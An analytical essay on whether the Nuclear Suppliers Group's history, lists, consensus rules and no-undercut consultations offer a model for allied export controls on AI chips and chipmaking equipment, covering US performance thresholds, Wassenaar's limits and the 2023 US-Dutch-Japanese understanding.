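# The Nuclear Suppliers Group as a Model for Allied Export Controls on AI Chips

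## How nuclear suppliers came to coordinate their exports

Only a few countries make the chips that train and run advanced AI models, and only a few make the machines that produce those chips. Some researchers and officials want these countries to coordinate what they sell and to whom, much as exporters of nuclear technology do through the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), an informal group of 48 governments. Whether the nuclear model would fit depends on how suppliers built it and on what it commits them to, which is less than its reputation suggests.

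An export licence is a government's permission to ship a particular good to a particular buyer abroad. The seller applies, and officials consider what the good can do, who wants it and why before they approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple calculations at once, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. Chipmaking equipment means the machines in a chip factory, such as the lithography tools that use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Officials call AI chips and chipmaking equipment dual-use items because they have military uses and many civilian ones. Such items are hard to control because officials can't simply ban the trade.

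Nuclear suppliers faced a similar problem. The hard part of building a nuclear bomb is getting the explosive material, which can be produced through enrichment or reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. Most power stations need a few per cent and weapons need around 90, but a plant that can enrich uranium for power stations can go on to enrich it for weapons. Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. A country that buys either kind of plant for its power programme therefore also gets much of what it needs to make a bomb.

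### A phrase nobody had defined

Trade in nuclear technology began after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, when the United States declassified much of what it knew. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, CIRUS, without safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The deal lacked safeguards partly because it predated the IAEA. When India also sought a power reactor, the United States called a first meeting of Western suppliers. According to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history that draws on newly opened British files, the participants left with a shared understanding of the problem but no system for dealing with it. France insisted on judging each sale case by case.

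Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons renounce them and accept inspection in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Under Article III.2, a party may supply a state without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, only if the material is under safeguards.

The treaty does not define "especially designed", so it was unclear whether the phrase covered a reactor coolant pump that a chemical plant could also use. An exporter whose government read the words strictly would lose orders to one whose government read them loosely. *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), identifies this commercial worry as a main concern of the talks that followed.

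Fifteen states from both sides of the Cold War held those talks in Vienna from 1971 to 1974, with a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, as chair. The group became known as the Zangger Committee. According to its own history, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), it aimed to define the phrase and to settle export conditions "on a basis of fair commercial competition". It produced two memoranda, one on nuclear material and one on equipment, which the IAEA published in September 1974 as INFCIRC/209.

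The Zangger Committee's list of controlled goods became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. For example, a committee member may sell a reactor to a country outside the NPT only if a safeguards agreement with the IAEA covers the nuclear material that the reactor uses or produces. The material must not go into explosives, and the buyer must not pass the goods on to another country outside the treaty unless that country accepts safeguards too.

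This was useful but narrow. The conditions applied only to buyers outside the NPT, on the reasoning that its members had already accepted inspection. The committee's decisions had no legal force, and diplomats at the time described the list as a lowest common denominator. The worst problem was that the arrangement depended on a treaty that France, a major exporter, had not joined. Charles Van Doren, a senior US official, told the British that it might have been wiser to draft the committee's conclusions without tying them to the NPT.

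### India's test and the London meetings

On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, with the help of Canadian and US technology. That July the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, discussed with his planning staff the idea of calling the main suppliers together, and the State Department wanted few of them in the room, to improve the odds of agreement. Seven governments took part at first: the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union. (Accounts differ on who did the inviting. SIPRI credits Britain, but the diplomatic note that Stewart found in the archives came from Washington.)

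The Soviet Union took part in the 1975 talks despite the Cold War. British officials considered Moscow generally tough on proliferation, and excluding a major exporter would have left buyers with a supplier outside the group.

The seven settled most of the agenda quickly. By the end of 1975 they had their own trigger list and a set of guidelines. A buyer's government would have to promise not to use the goods for a nuclear explosion, protect them physically against theft, and give assurances about transferring them to third countries. An enrichment plant could not enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent. Suppliers would show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, a term that left each of them much discretion.

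These guidelines went further than the Zangger conditions in one respect, because they covered sales to NPT members as well as to non-members. The coverage was wider because France, which disliked the NPT, opposed treating buyers differently according to whether they had signed it and had asked for confirmation that the guidelines applied to both groups.

France also blocked the measure that several of the other suppliers wanted most. Britain, Canada and the United States wanted to make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, so that a supplier would permit an export only if the buyer accepted inspection of every peaceful nuclear activity in the country. Under ordinary safeguards, if a country with three reactors buys a fourth, inspectors watch only the fourth and the nuclear material passing through it. Full-scope safeguards prevent the buyer from running a secret reactor alongside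 an inspected one. Before the meeting of September 1975, British officials counted four of the seven suppliers in favour and two more who would agree if France did.

France refused to demand full-scope safeguards from every customer. Under de Gaulle it had built its foreign policy on independence from the superpowers, and it regarded the NPT as discriminatory. The treaty requires full-scope safeguards of its members without nuclear weapons, so demanding them would have meant enforcing a treaty France had declined to sign. French officials also said they didn't want a nuclear version of CoCom, the Western committee for controlling exports to the Soviet bloc, in which each ally could veto the others' sales. The British tried a workaround they called "contamination", under which any facility that safeguarded material passed through would itself come under safeguards. The Americans doubted the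 scheme would work, but hoped the French would dislike it enough to accept a compromise requiring full-scope safeguards only for sales of the most sensitive equipment. In late November 1975, France accepted the guidelines without a full-scope condition.

France nonetheless showed concern about the spread of nuclear weapons. It had already tightened the terms of its sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, and in 1977 it told Pakistan that it was cancelling the sale.

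Meanwhile the group had grown to fifteen governments, with new members including the Netherlands, Italy, East Germany and Poland. It considered admitting Australia but decided against it, since admitting one country because it had uranium would have meant inviting South Africa, Niger and Gabon too. Members had tried to keep the meetings secret, but press leaks made that hopeless, and exporters needed to know the rules anyway. In February 1978 the IAEA published the guidelines as INFCIRC/254.

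By then the group had stopped meeting. After its full session in September 1977, it did not hold another until March 1991.

Stewart's evidence suggests that the fourteen-year gap between meetings owed as much to American choice as to French obstruction. The usual explanation, and the main one SIPRI gives, is pressure from developing countries. Many of their governments saw a "supplier cartel" that was undermining their right under the NPT to peaceful technology, and the members did not want to provoke them by setting up something permanent. French officials used this argument, but documents Stewart found show that they also told the British they would not block another meeting if there was a general wish for one, though they saw no need for it. West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union all wanted to carry on. The United States was the government that could have pressed for a meeting, but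 under President Carter it had other priorities. Carter's officials cared most about reprocessing, and they had got the Pakistani plant cancelled. They put their hopes in a broad international study of nuclear fuel technology, which Joseph Nye, the official in charge of non-proliferation, later described to Stewart as a way of putting off the full-scope question.

The guidelines stayed in force throughout, and members still talked in pairs, but they had no forum where they could deal with new problems as a group. When Britain learned that Pakistan was buying inverters, an ordinary industrial component, for its enrichment programme, it had to lobby the other supplier countries one by one.

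### Iraq and the Warsaw decisions

Although Iraq had signed the NPT and accepted inspection, it pursued a secret weapons programme. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, much of the Iraqi effort went into buying dual-use goods that were not on any nuclear list and then making the restricted items at home. The trigger list did nothing to stop this, because Iraq didn't need to buy the items on it.

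The scandal gave the suppliers a reason to meet again, though some of the groundwork already existed. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on dual-use goods, objected to accounts that said the problem was "suddenly discovered" in Iraq. He thought the Gulf War was largely responsible for how quickly the suppliers agreed, but that the idea did not come from the war. A committee of the 1990 NPT review conference had also called on suppliers to require full-scope safeguards.

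French policy changed too. By March 1991 French officials were signalling that they could accept full-scope safeguards and were reconsidering the NPT. Staying outside the treaty made less sense after the Cold War, and it was hurting France's credibility on disarmament. France decided to join in 1991 and acceded in August 1992. By then a majority of the group, including the United States and Germany, already required full-scope safeguards under their own policies, though terms varied and enforcement was patchy. France had been the last big holdout, so the remaining work was mostly to make the terms the same.

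In Warsaw in the spring of 1992, the members agreed that a state without nuclear weapons would have to accept safeguards on all its current and future nuclear activities before it could buy anything significant from the trigger list. There were exceptions for safety and for existing contracts, and in 2008 the group made a much larger one for India. The members also adopted a second set of guidelines, for dual-use goods, with its own list. They set up a system for telling each other about refused sales and agreed to meet at least once a year. The dual-use rules had taken a working group four meetings over nine months, which is fast given that many of the goods had large civilian markets and many governments had firms selling them.

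One old problem survived. On enrichment and reprocessing technology, the most dangerous exports of all, the members still could not get beyond "restraint".

Stewart concludes that the NSG of the 1970s was incomplete and became a functioning regime only in the 1990s. On the facts this seems right. The meetings that began in 1975, the usual founding date, produced a list and a partial set of conditions. Nearly everything that makes the group useful from day to day (dual-use controls, regular meetings, shared information about refusals, a uniform demand on buyers) came roughly seventeen years later. That delay matters for anyone who hopes to copy the model quickly.

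Stewart also thinks, more speculatively, that the group would probably have become the main forum for controlling the dual-use goods that Pakistan and Iraq were seeking if it had kept meeting after 1977, even without agreement on full-scope safeguards. The same files give a reason to doubt this. Britain kept its worries about Pakistan out of the group partly because the Soviet Union was a member, and London feared that Moscow would exploit them. France preferred informal approaches too. Even if the group had met every year, its members might not have raised the cases that mattered.

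### What members commit to today

The group describes its rules in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The members take every decision by consensus, so any one of the 48 governments can block a change to the guidelines or the lists. They hold a plenary once a year. The group has no secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna handles the paperwork, the United States runs the information system, and Germany hosts the website.

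The guidelines are not legally binding, but each government promises to apply them through its own law. In the United States, the Commerce Department handles dual-use goods, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles nuclear equipment and material, and the Energy Department handles technology and assistance, according to the Commission's brochure *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Each government decides its own licence applications, and the group never votes on a sale. Under a principle adopted in 1994, a supplier should approve a transfer only when satisfied that it won't contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, so a buyer that meets every other condition still has no right to the goods.

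A government can join the Nuclear Suppliers Group only if all existing members agree. They consider whether it can supply listed goods or has them passing through its territory, whether it follows the guidelines and has a working export-control law to enforce them, and whether it belongs to and complies with the NPT or an equivalent treaty. They also consider its general support for non-proliferation. Members weigh these factors, and meeting all of them does not guarantee admission.

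A member that breaks the rules faces no automatic consequences because, as NTI notes, the group is a voluntary association with no formal means of enforcing compliance. Two years after the Warsaw meeting, Russia's supply of enriched uranium and a power plant to India raised concerns that members were not keeping their commitments, but the other members could do little more than object.

The NSG says that its members rarely refuse a sale, and that almost all refusals involve countries with nuclear activities that inspectors can't see. Outsiders have to take this largely on trust because the group neither collects nor publishes figures on approvals and refusals, as Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025) note in *Non-proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*. The nearest figure they found is a European Union total for all dual-use goods, nuclear or not. EU governments refused 813 licences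 in 2022, equal to 0.04 per cent of the value of the EU's exports to the rest of the world.

A refusal matters mainly because of how the other suppliers respond. Suppose a trading company abroad orders a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by mass, from a German manufacturer. Geologists use mass spectrometers, and an enrichment plant can use one to check its uranium. The model ordered is one of those on the dual-use list, so the manufacturer applies for a licence.

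The 2019 version of the dual-use guidelines, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), sets out what German officials should do. They get a statement from the end user saying what the instrument is for and where it will be, and an assurance that neither the instrument nor any copy will go into a nuclear explosive or an uninspected nuclear plant. They then consider whether the stated use suits both the instrument and the buyer, and whether the buyer has a record of clandestine purchases, has already been refused, or has diverted an earlier shipment. They also consider whether the buyer's country is in the NPT, with full-scope safeguards in force. If, for example, the company claims to be equipping a water-testing laboratory but can't produce an address for it, Germany refuses the export.

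Germany then sends the other members a denial notification. In the early 1990s these notices circulated slowly enough to cause complaints, and the members moved to a computerised system. Meanwhile, the company takes its order to a Japanese manufacturer. Japanese officials find the German notice. Under what the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls the "no undercut policy", they must consult Germany before approving the sale. When they do, German officials explain what worried them.

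After consulting Germany, Japan decides for itself. If it also refuses, the company doesn't get the spectrometer and the German firm hasn't lost the order to a competitor, which makes it easier for Germany to refuse next time. If Japan thinks Germany misjudged the buyer, it can approve the sale, because the rule doesn't give Germany a veto. The published dual-use guidelines are weaker, saying only that suppliers should exchange information and consult "as necessary and appropriate". The firm duty to consult first comes from the procedures that members agreed at Warsaw.

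The company can still turn to a manufacturer in a country outside the group. Officials there don't receive the German notice and haven't promised to contact the German government.

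## What is controlled: item lists and performance thresholds

Germany could block the mass spectrometer's export because that model was on the dual-use list. The entry had to cover instruments suitable for an enrichment plant but exclude most others. Officials who want to control AI chips face the same drafting problem, but chips improve much faster than mass spectrometers.

The trigger list defines goods by what their makers built them for, as its "especially designed" wording implies. The group describes the list as illustrative in an account the IAEA published in May 2026, so governments have to interpret it when they meet an unfamiliar product. This approach fails for products such as mass spectrometers and furnaces, which have no inherent nuclear purpose. The dual-use list therefore describes ordinary products by measurable properties such as strength, temperature or precision. The group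 calls this list "definitive", and members try to word each entry narrowly to cover only items that are both "significant" and "controllable". The US rules for AI chips also rely on numbers, mainly the speed at which a chip calculates.

### The trouble with inverters

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it, as a gas, in a very fast rotor. An inverter supplies the motor with the alternating current it needs, at a far higher frequency than the 50 or 60 hertz of mains electricity. Inverters also run lifts and many other machines, but few inverters reach the frequencies a centrifuge needs.

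When Britain first suspected in 1976 that Pakistan wanted inverters for its enrichment programme, no list covered them. Britain could act alone, persuade a few other governments to join it, or seek a general rule for all such goods, though it soon had no forum in which to seek one. According to files that Stewart found, Britain did not settle on its own export controls until October 1978. A Department of Trade official accepted them as the "only practicable way" of stopping the sale, but he doubted they would work and worried that they would harm ordinary trade. He assumed that officials would refuse a licence only if the inverters could be used with centrifuges and probably would be.

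Britain then drew up a list of eleven governments to approach. It believed that firms in five of the countries (the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland) made suitable inverters, and that firms in the other six might. It left out other countries, including the Soviet Union, China and India, that it thought could make inverters if they wished. By then Pakistan was getting its centrifuges to work. In 1981 Britain tried the Zangger Committee, but the committee's mandate covered only specially designed goods, so it adopted only limited measures. The dual-use list came sixteen years after the first warning.

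The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 2 Guidelines* (2023) lists inverters that meet all three of these thresholds: a multiphase output of at least 40 volt-amperes, an operating frequency of 600 hertz or more, and frequency control better than 0.2 per cent. An inverter inside a machine tool counts if it would meet them when removed. The list also covers software that unlocks this performance, so a manufacturer can't avoid the controls by shipping a capable inverter with a software limit and sending the key later.

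Inverters appear on the trigger list as well. The entry in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023) has the same figures for frequency and stability, but covers only inverters especially designed or prepared for centrifuge motors. Two nearly identical inverters can therefore come under different rules. Full-scope safeguards are a condition of supply only for the one made for centrifuges.

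Buyers can get around a numerical limit by ordering something just below it. To address this, the members have had a "catch-all" rule since 2004 that requires a licence for an unlisted item if it is, or may be, intended for a nuclear explosive programme. Such a rule would have let Britain stop the Pakistani order in 1976 without amending any list, provided officials knew what the order was for.

The nuclear regime also uses thresholds. They last because the physics behind them doesn't change. A centrifuge that could enrich uranium in 1978 could still do it today. Members can revise the lists after every annual plenary, and many of the revisions are small. In 2019, according to the IAEA, they replaced an outdated unit of mass in the entry for mass spectrometers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) highlighted only one change from its 2025 plenary, to the entry for turboexpanders, which are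 machines that cool a gas by letting it expand. Members lowered the temperature range in the entry and added helium.

### How the US rules measure a chip

The US Commerce Department first restricted AI chips by performance in October 2022, for sales to China. Simply counting operations would have been misleading, because a chip works faster on numbers with fewer digits. The department therefore multiplies speed by the length of the numbers in bits. The October 2023 version of the rule named the result total processing performance, or TPP:

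TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. That counts as two operations, which is why the TPP formula includes a factor of 2. Manufacturers' data sheets generally count both operations already. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP because the bit length is halved.

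| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Link to other chips (gigabytes per second) | Over the 2022 limits | Over the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 was just over the first limit and exactly at the second. The speed of this link mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia then made the H800, an H100 with its link cut from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. It calculated as fast as the H100, at more than three times the 4,800 limit, though buyers lost some efficiency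 in large clusters. Because its link was below the second limit, Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence.

The October 2023 rule dropped the link condition, so it covered the H800. It also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, to stop buyers from combining several small unrestricted chips to match a restricted one. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. A milder tier, in which exporters could sometimes give notice instead of getting a licence, began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

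Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 on 814 square millimetres, a density of 2.9. It stayed outside the milder tier by 32 points of TPP on one test and 0.3 of density on the other. Its memory was also faster than the H100's. Neither rule counted memory speed, which matters a great deal when a trained model is answering users. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, and that summer it agreed to grant licences.

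### Limits that have to move

In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell certain chips to China. It now considers them case by case, subject to conditions on volume and testing, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which is an H100 with larger and faster memory, is well below both limits. Chips with a TPP over 4,800 still need a licence, but the TPP limit for case-by-case review is more than four times as high.

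The H200 was as capable as before, but the politics had changed and American buyers had something better in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, whose B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. A limit set this way rises as the best American chips improve.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) had objected to that approach. In an August 2025 letter to the commerce secretary, its chairman, John Moolenaar, proposed a "rolling technical threshold" tied to China's progress. The United States would sell China no chip more than marginally better than the best that China could make in commercial quantities. Intelligence agencies would assess Chinese production each year, and officials would set limits for TPP, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth. To prevent "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", Moolenaar also wanted to cap China's total computing power at 10 per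 cent of America's, counting both Chinese-made and imported chips.

The total addresses a weakness in rules that apply to one chip at a time. The rolling limit is odder by nuclear standards, since nobody would propose selling a country better centrifuges because it had learned to make better ones itself. It makes sense only if the aim is to keep China buying American chips while the United States stays ahead, and Moolenaar gave both as aims. The limit would also depend on an intelligence estimate that exporters can't check.

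The AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, is blunter. It would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and let Congress block licences for other advanced chips, much as it can block arms sales. That is simple to administer, but once American buyers have moved on to the next generation, Nvidia will have the same case for selling Blackwell that it had for the H200.

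Laws that regulate AI models by the amount of computation used to train them also have this problem. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the European Union's threshold is static, while the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. More frequent reviews would help a little, but US officials have not yet settled whether a chip limit is meant to mark a dangerous level of performance, preserve a lead over China or match the performance of last year's product. The nuclear suppliers review their lists every year and agree on the purpose of their thresholds.

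### Are chips like uranium?

The strongest case for a nuclear-style limit is that AI depends on chips as bombs depend on fissile material. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, and they cite the NSG as a precedent. They want to keep chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. The US rules, by contrast, mainly target China.

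A year earlier, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) had made the comparison with more reservations in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They noted that a chip is more like a centrifuge than uranium, because it does the processing, and that a data centre is more like an enrichment plant.

The analogy holds only if the input is indispensable. Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without fissile material, however good the design. For chips, Hendrycks and his co-authors cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computation used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. That is good evidence that more computation makes better models, but not that any particular dangerous ability needs a particular amount. Sastry and colleagues mention AlphaFold 2, which beat people at predicting the shapes of proteins after training on about a hundredth of the computation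 GPT-4 used.

Copying is a worse problem, because a trained model is stored as a file of numbers, its weights, and anyone with the file can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. Sastry and colleagues concede that this has no obvious parallel in nuclear proliferation, where someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium. They describe researchers who used one graphics processor and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published. Hendrycks and colleagues respond that governments must protect weights as well as chips. They are probably right, but this would require a second system of control, for files that can be downloaded across borders.

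AI chips appear easier to control than nuclear dual-use goods because fewer companies make them. Sastry and colleagues report that each dual-use good on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage, since it sets the most concentrated parts of the chip supply chain against ordinary industrial goods in the nuclear one. The concentration may also not last, because refusing to sell to China gives Chinese firms a reason to build their own supply chain. Those firms were still far behind in 2025. Moolenaar's letter cites a Commerce Department projection of at most 200,000 AI chips from Huawei that year, when US companies were deploying about 14 million from all sources.

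Chips can be counted, and a large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much power. But chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder than uranium to detect at a port. A company in China can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet, which isn't possible with enriched uranium. Moolenaar called this a loophole and wanted the same threshold for rented chips as for sold ones. Sastry and colleagues see an advantage in renting, since a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a seller can't easily recall a shipment. That works if the provider knows who the customer is. Ansari warns that a customer refused by one provider can spread the work across several.

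Civilian demand also differs, because enriched uranium has a few well-understood uses, whereas businesses want AI chips for almost everything. Sastry and colleagues argue that controls can still be narrow, because data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Narrow controls protect people who buy phones and laptops, but do less for the companies that want AI chips, most of which have ordinary commercial reasons. The 4,800 limit also caught a consumer product, the RTX 4090 gaming card, and Nvidia brought out a slightly slower version for China.

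The nuclear analogy is weakest in that the dangerous amount of computation, unlike that of uranium, falls over time. Inspectors assume that about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, could be enough for a bomb, and better software won't make a harmless quantity dangerous. Every year, better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability. Developers may also learn to spread training across many smaller sites, which would be harder to find.

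Sastry and colleagues reply that although matching last year's best model gets cheaper, building this year's best takes more computation than before, so whoever controls the chips can still influence who leads. This is a reasonable defence of controls on China, because the United States cares about its position relative to China. It supports Hendrycks and colleagues' purpose much less, because a terrorist group that wants help with a pathogen needs only a model that is good enough, and the number of chips required for that keeps falling. For such cases, Sastry and colleagues expect controls to affect when a capability spreads, and they want governments to use the delay to build defences.

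## How suppliers agree: consensus, small groups and US pressure

An American limit on chipmaking equipment achieves little if a Dutch or Japanese firm can take the order instead. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands all belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate their controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. The three governments handled chip controls outside it, even though its list already included the most advanced lithography machines.

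### Why not Wassenaar?

The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom, the West's Cold War export-control committee, in 1996. Its founding members included Russia, and they wrote into the founding document that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". That commitment is hard to reconcile with a control aimed at China.

Any change to the list needs the agreement of all 42 members. Russia, which has faced heavy Western technology controls since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, has made clear that it will veto changes, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a paper by Gregory Allen and Emily Benson published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Even in favourable conditions, a new entry can take up to three years, according to Allen and Isaac Goldston in CSIS's *Understanding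 U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, rewrote its chip limits after one year.

A regime that decides by consensus can still update its controls. The NSG also decides by consensus and includes Russia, yet its members agreed in 2025 to change the entry for turboexpanders. But Russia has its own reasons for not wanting more countries to get nuclear weapons, and no obvious reason to help the United States keep lithography machines from China.

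The veto mattered because the list has a gap. It covers a lithography machine if the machine's light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or if the machine can print features of 45 nanometres or less. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines qualify easily. The next most advanced type, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, shine light of exactly 193 nanometres through a layer of water, so they fall just outside the wavelength limit. For feature size, governments have to use a fixed formula:

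Minimum feature size = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. For an immersion machine with an aperture of 1.35, the formula gives about 50 nanometres, so that limit doesn't cover the machine either. The formula also doesn't account for the finer patterns chipmakers can print with the same machine by exposing each wafer several times.

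Wassenaar's members also have weaker obligations to each other after one refuses a sale. Each sale is "the sole responsibility" of the exporting state, so another member can approve the sale without consulting the one that refused. For the more sensitive goods, it must report the approval, but only afterwards. Under these rules, Japan could have shipped the mass spectrometer and then told Germany.

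Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Hideki Tomoshige argued for a replacement in CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, soon after the US rules of October 2022. They wanted a coalition that included Singapore, Israel and Taiwan, which have large chip industries but don't belong to Wassenaar. Its members would share information, tell each other about exports in advance and coordinate their checks on end users. The three cited Project 909, China's effort in the 1990s to build up its own chip industry. Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers sold the project sensitive equipment before US regulators had finished discussing applications from US firms.

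A smaller group would lose legitimacy, however. Developing countries called the NSG a cartel even though it had members from both sides of the Cold War, and a club of American allies that also compete with Chinese firms would find that charge harder to rebut. Controls can also drive buyers to other suppliers. Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, said that Chinese customers could find alternatives to some American tools in Japan, Europe and Singapore. Applied Materials, a US equipment maker, cut its sales forecast for one quarter by about $400 million after the October rules. The risk of losing buyers is mostly an argument against the United States acting alone, since a regime that included Japan and the Netherlands would block much of the switch to foreign suppliers. It would not stop Chinese chipmakers from turning to Chinese toolmakers.

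### The understanding of January 2023

The United States acted alone at first. On 7 October 2022 it restricted 11 types of advanced chipmaking equipment for which it believed buyers had no foreign substitute. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping any factory in China make advanced chips. Allen and Benson give two reasons for the timing. Chinese firms, expecting controls, were buying equipment as fast as they could, and US officials wanted to show that the United States would not ask allies to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself.

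The United States was gambling that the Netherlands and Japan would join its export controls. Allen and Benson thought that China would probably need decades to replace the American machines by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. On 27 January 2023 both countries agreed to join them, according to The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access*. The three governments published no text, and some officials preferred to call the result an "understanding". The governments seem to have kept quiet mainly to give China less reason to retaliate.

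Allen and Benson pieced together the agreement's contents from the structure of the industry, the US rules and Dutch law. People who knew about the talks confirmed that Japan and the Netherlands would restrict sales of advanced lithography equipment to China and would not "backfill", meaning they would stop their own firms from selling China substitutes for the machines that American firms could no longer sell there. Allen and Benson inferred that the threshold for lithography was immersion DUV.

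The national rules that followed largely confirmed this. In July 2023 Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment, used to clean wafers, deposit and etch layers on them, heat-treat them, print patterns and inspect masks. The Netherlands had refused to license EUV machines for China since 2019, and from September 2023 it also required a licence for ASML's more advanced immersion machines and some deposition equipment. Both countries' rules describe the goods without naming China, and officials consider the destination when they decide on a licence.

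The Netherlands and Japan agreed to less than the United States had imposed on its own firms. Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official, told the Senate in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese citizens would still be free to support advanced chipmaking in China, for example by servicing machines. He also said that the allies would not blacklist particular Chinese companies or restrict goods that China could use to build its own chipmaking equipment. Japan did not adopt the US presumption that license applications would be refused. The Netherlands did not restrict ASML's older immersion machines until 2024, and in June 2026 it still restricted them only in part, according to *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026).

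The months between the agreement and the rules also gave China time to buy more chipmaking equipment. It imported $5 billion of it in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of the equipment imported in those two months of 2023 came from the Netherlands and Japan.

| | NSG | Wassenaar | 2023 understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Common lists of nuclear and dual-use goods | Common lists of arms and dual-use goods | No published common list; each country has its own |
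| Sharing refusals | Members notify one another | Members notify one another | No published procedure |
| No-undercut rule | Consult before approving a sale that another member refused | Report the approval afterwards, for sensitive goods | Promise not to replace withdrawn US equipment |
| Meetings | Annual plenary | Annual plenary | No published schedule |
| Members | 48, including Russia and China | 42, including Russia but not China | 3 |

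The promise not to backfill is the closest the understanding comes to a no-undercut rule, but it applies to whole categories of equipment. If the Netherlands refuses to sell a machine to one suspicious factory, no published rule requires it to warn Japan. That may matter less among three governments than among 48, because officials can call each other. It will matter more if the group grows, as Allen and Benson thought it should. Candidates include Germany, which makes key components for lithography machines, and South Korea, which makes both chips and equipment.

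### How US rules reach foreign machines

The United States has since offered its allies an incentive to keep their controls close to its own. In September 2024 the Commerce Department created a licence exception, Implemented Export Controls, that lets exporters send certain quantum computers, chipmaking tools and other advanced goods without a US licence to countries with equivalent controls on them. Each ally still sets its own rules, and its firms can trade more easily. An arrangement like this could add countries one at a time without requiring them to agree on a charter.

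The foreign direct product rule works by compulsion, extending US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Suppose ASML assembles a lithography machine in the Netherlands with ordinary control chips that a factory in Taiwan made using an American etching tool. Under a December 2024 version of the rule, one such chip can be enough to bring the whole machine under US jurisdiction. Almost every chip factory uses American tools, so Allen and Goldston conclude that effectively all chips count as American for this purpose. The exporter of a covered machine needs permission from Washington as well as from its own government. If it ships without permission, it risks penalties and the loss of American parts and software.

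Allied governments have no real equivalent, and this has hurt Japan. In 2019 it began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms moved production to subsidiaries there, where the rule did not apply.

The December 2024 rule exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which had controls of their own. It did not exempt South Korea, though US officials left open the possibility of doing so if the country adopted equivalent controls. The exemption let the United States threaten its closest partners with the rule without applying it to them.

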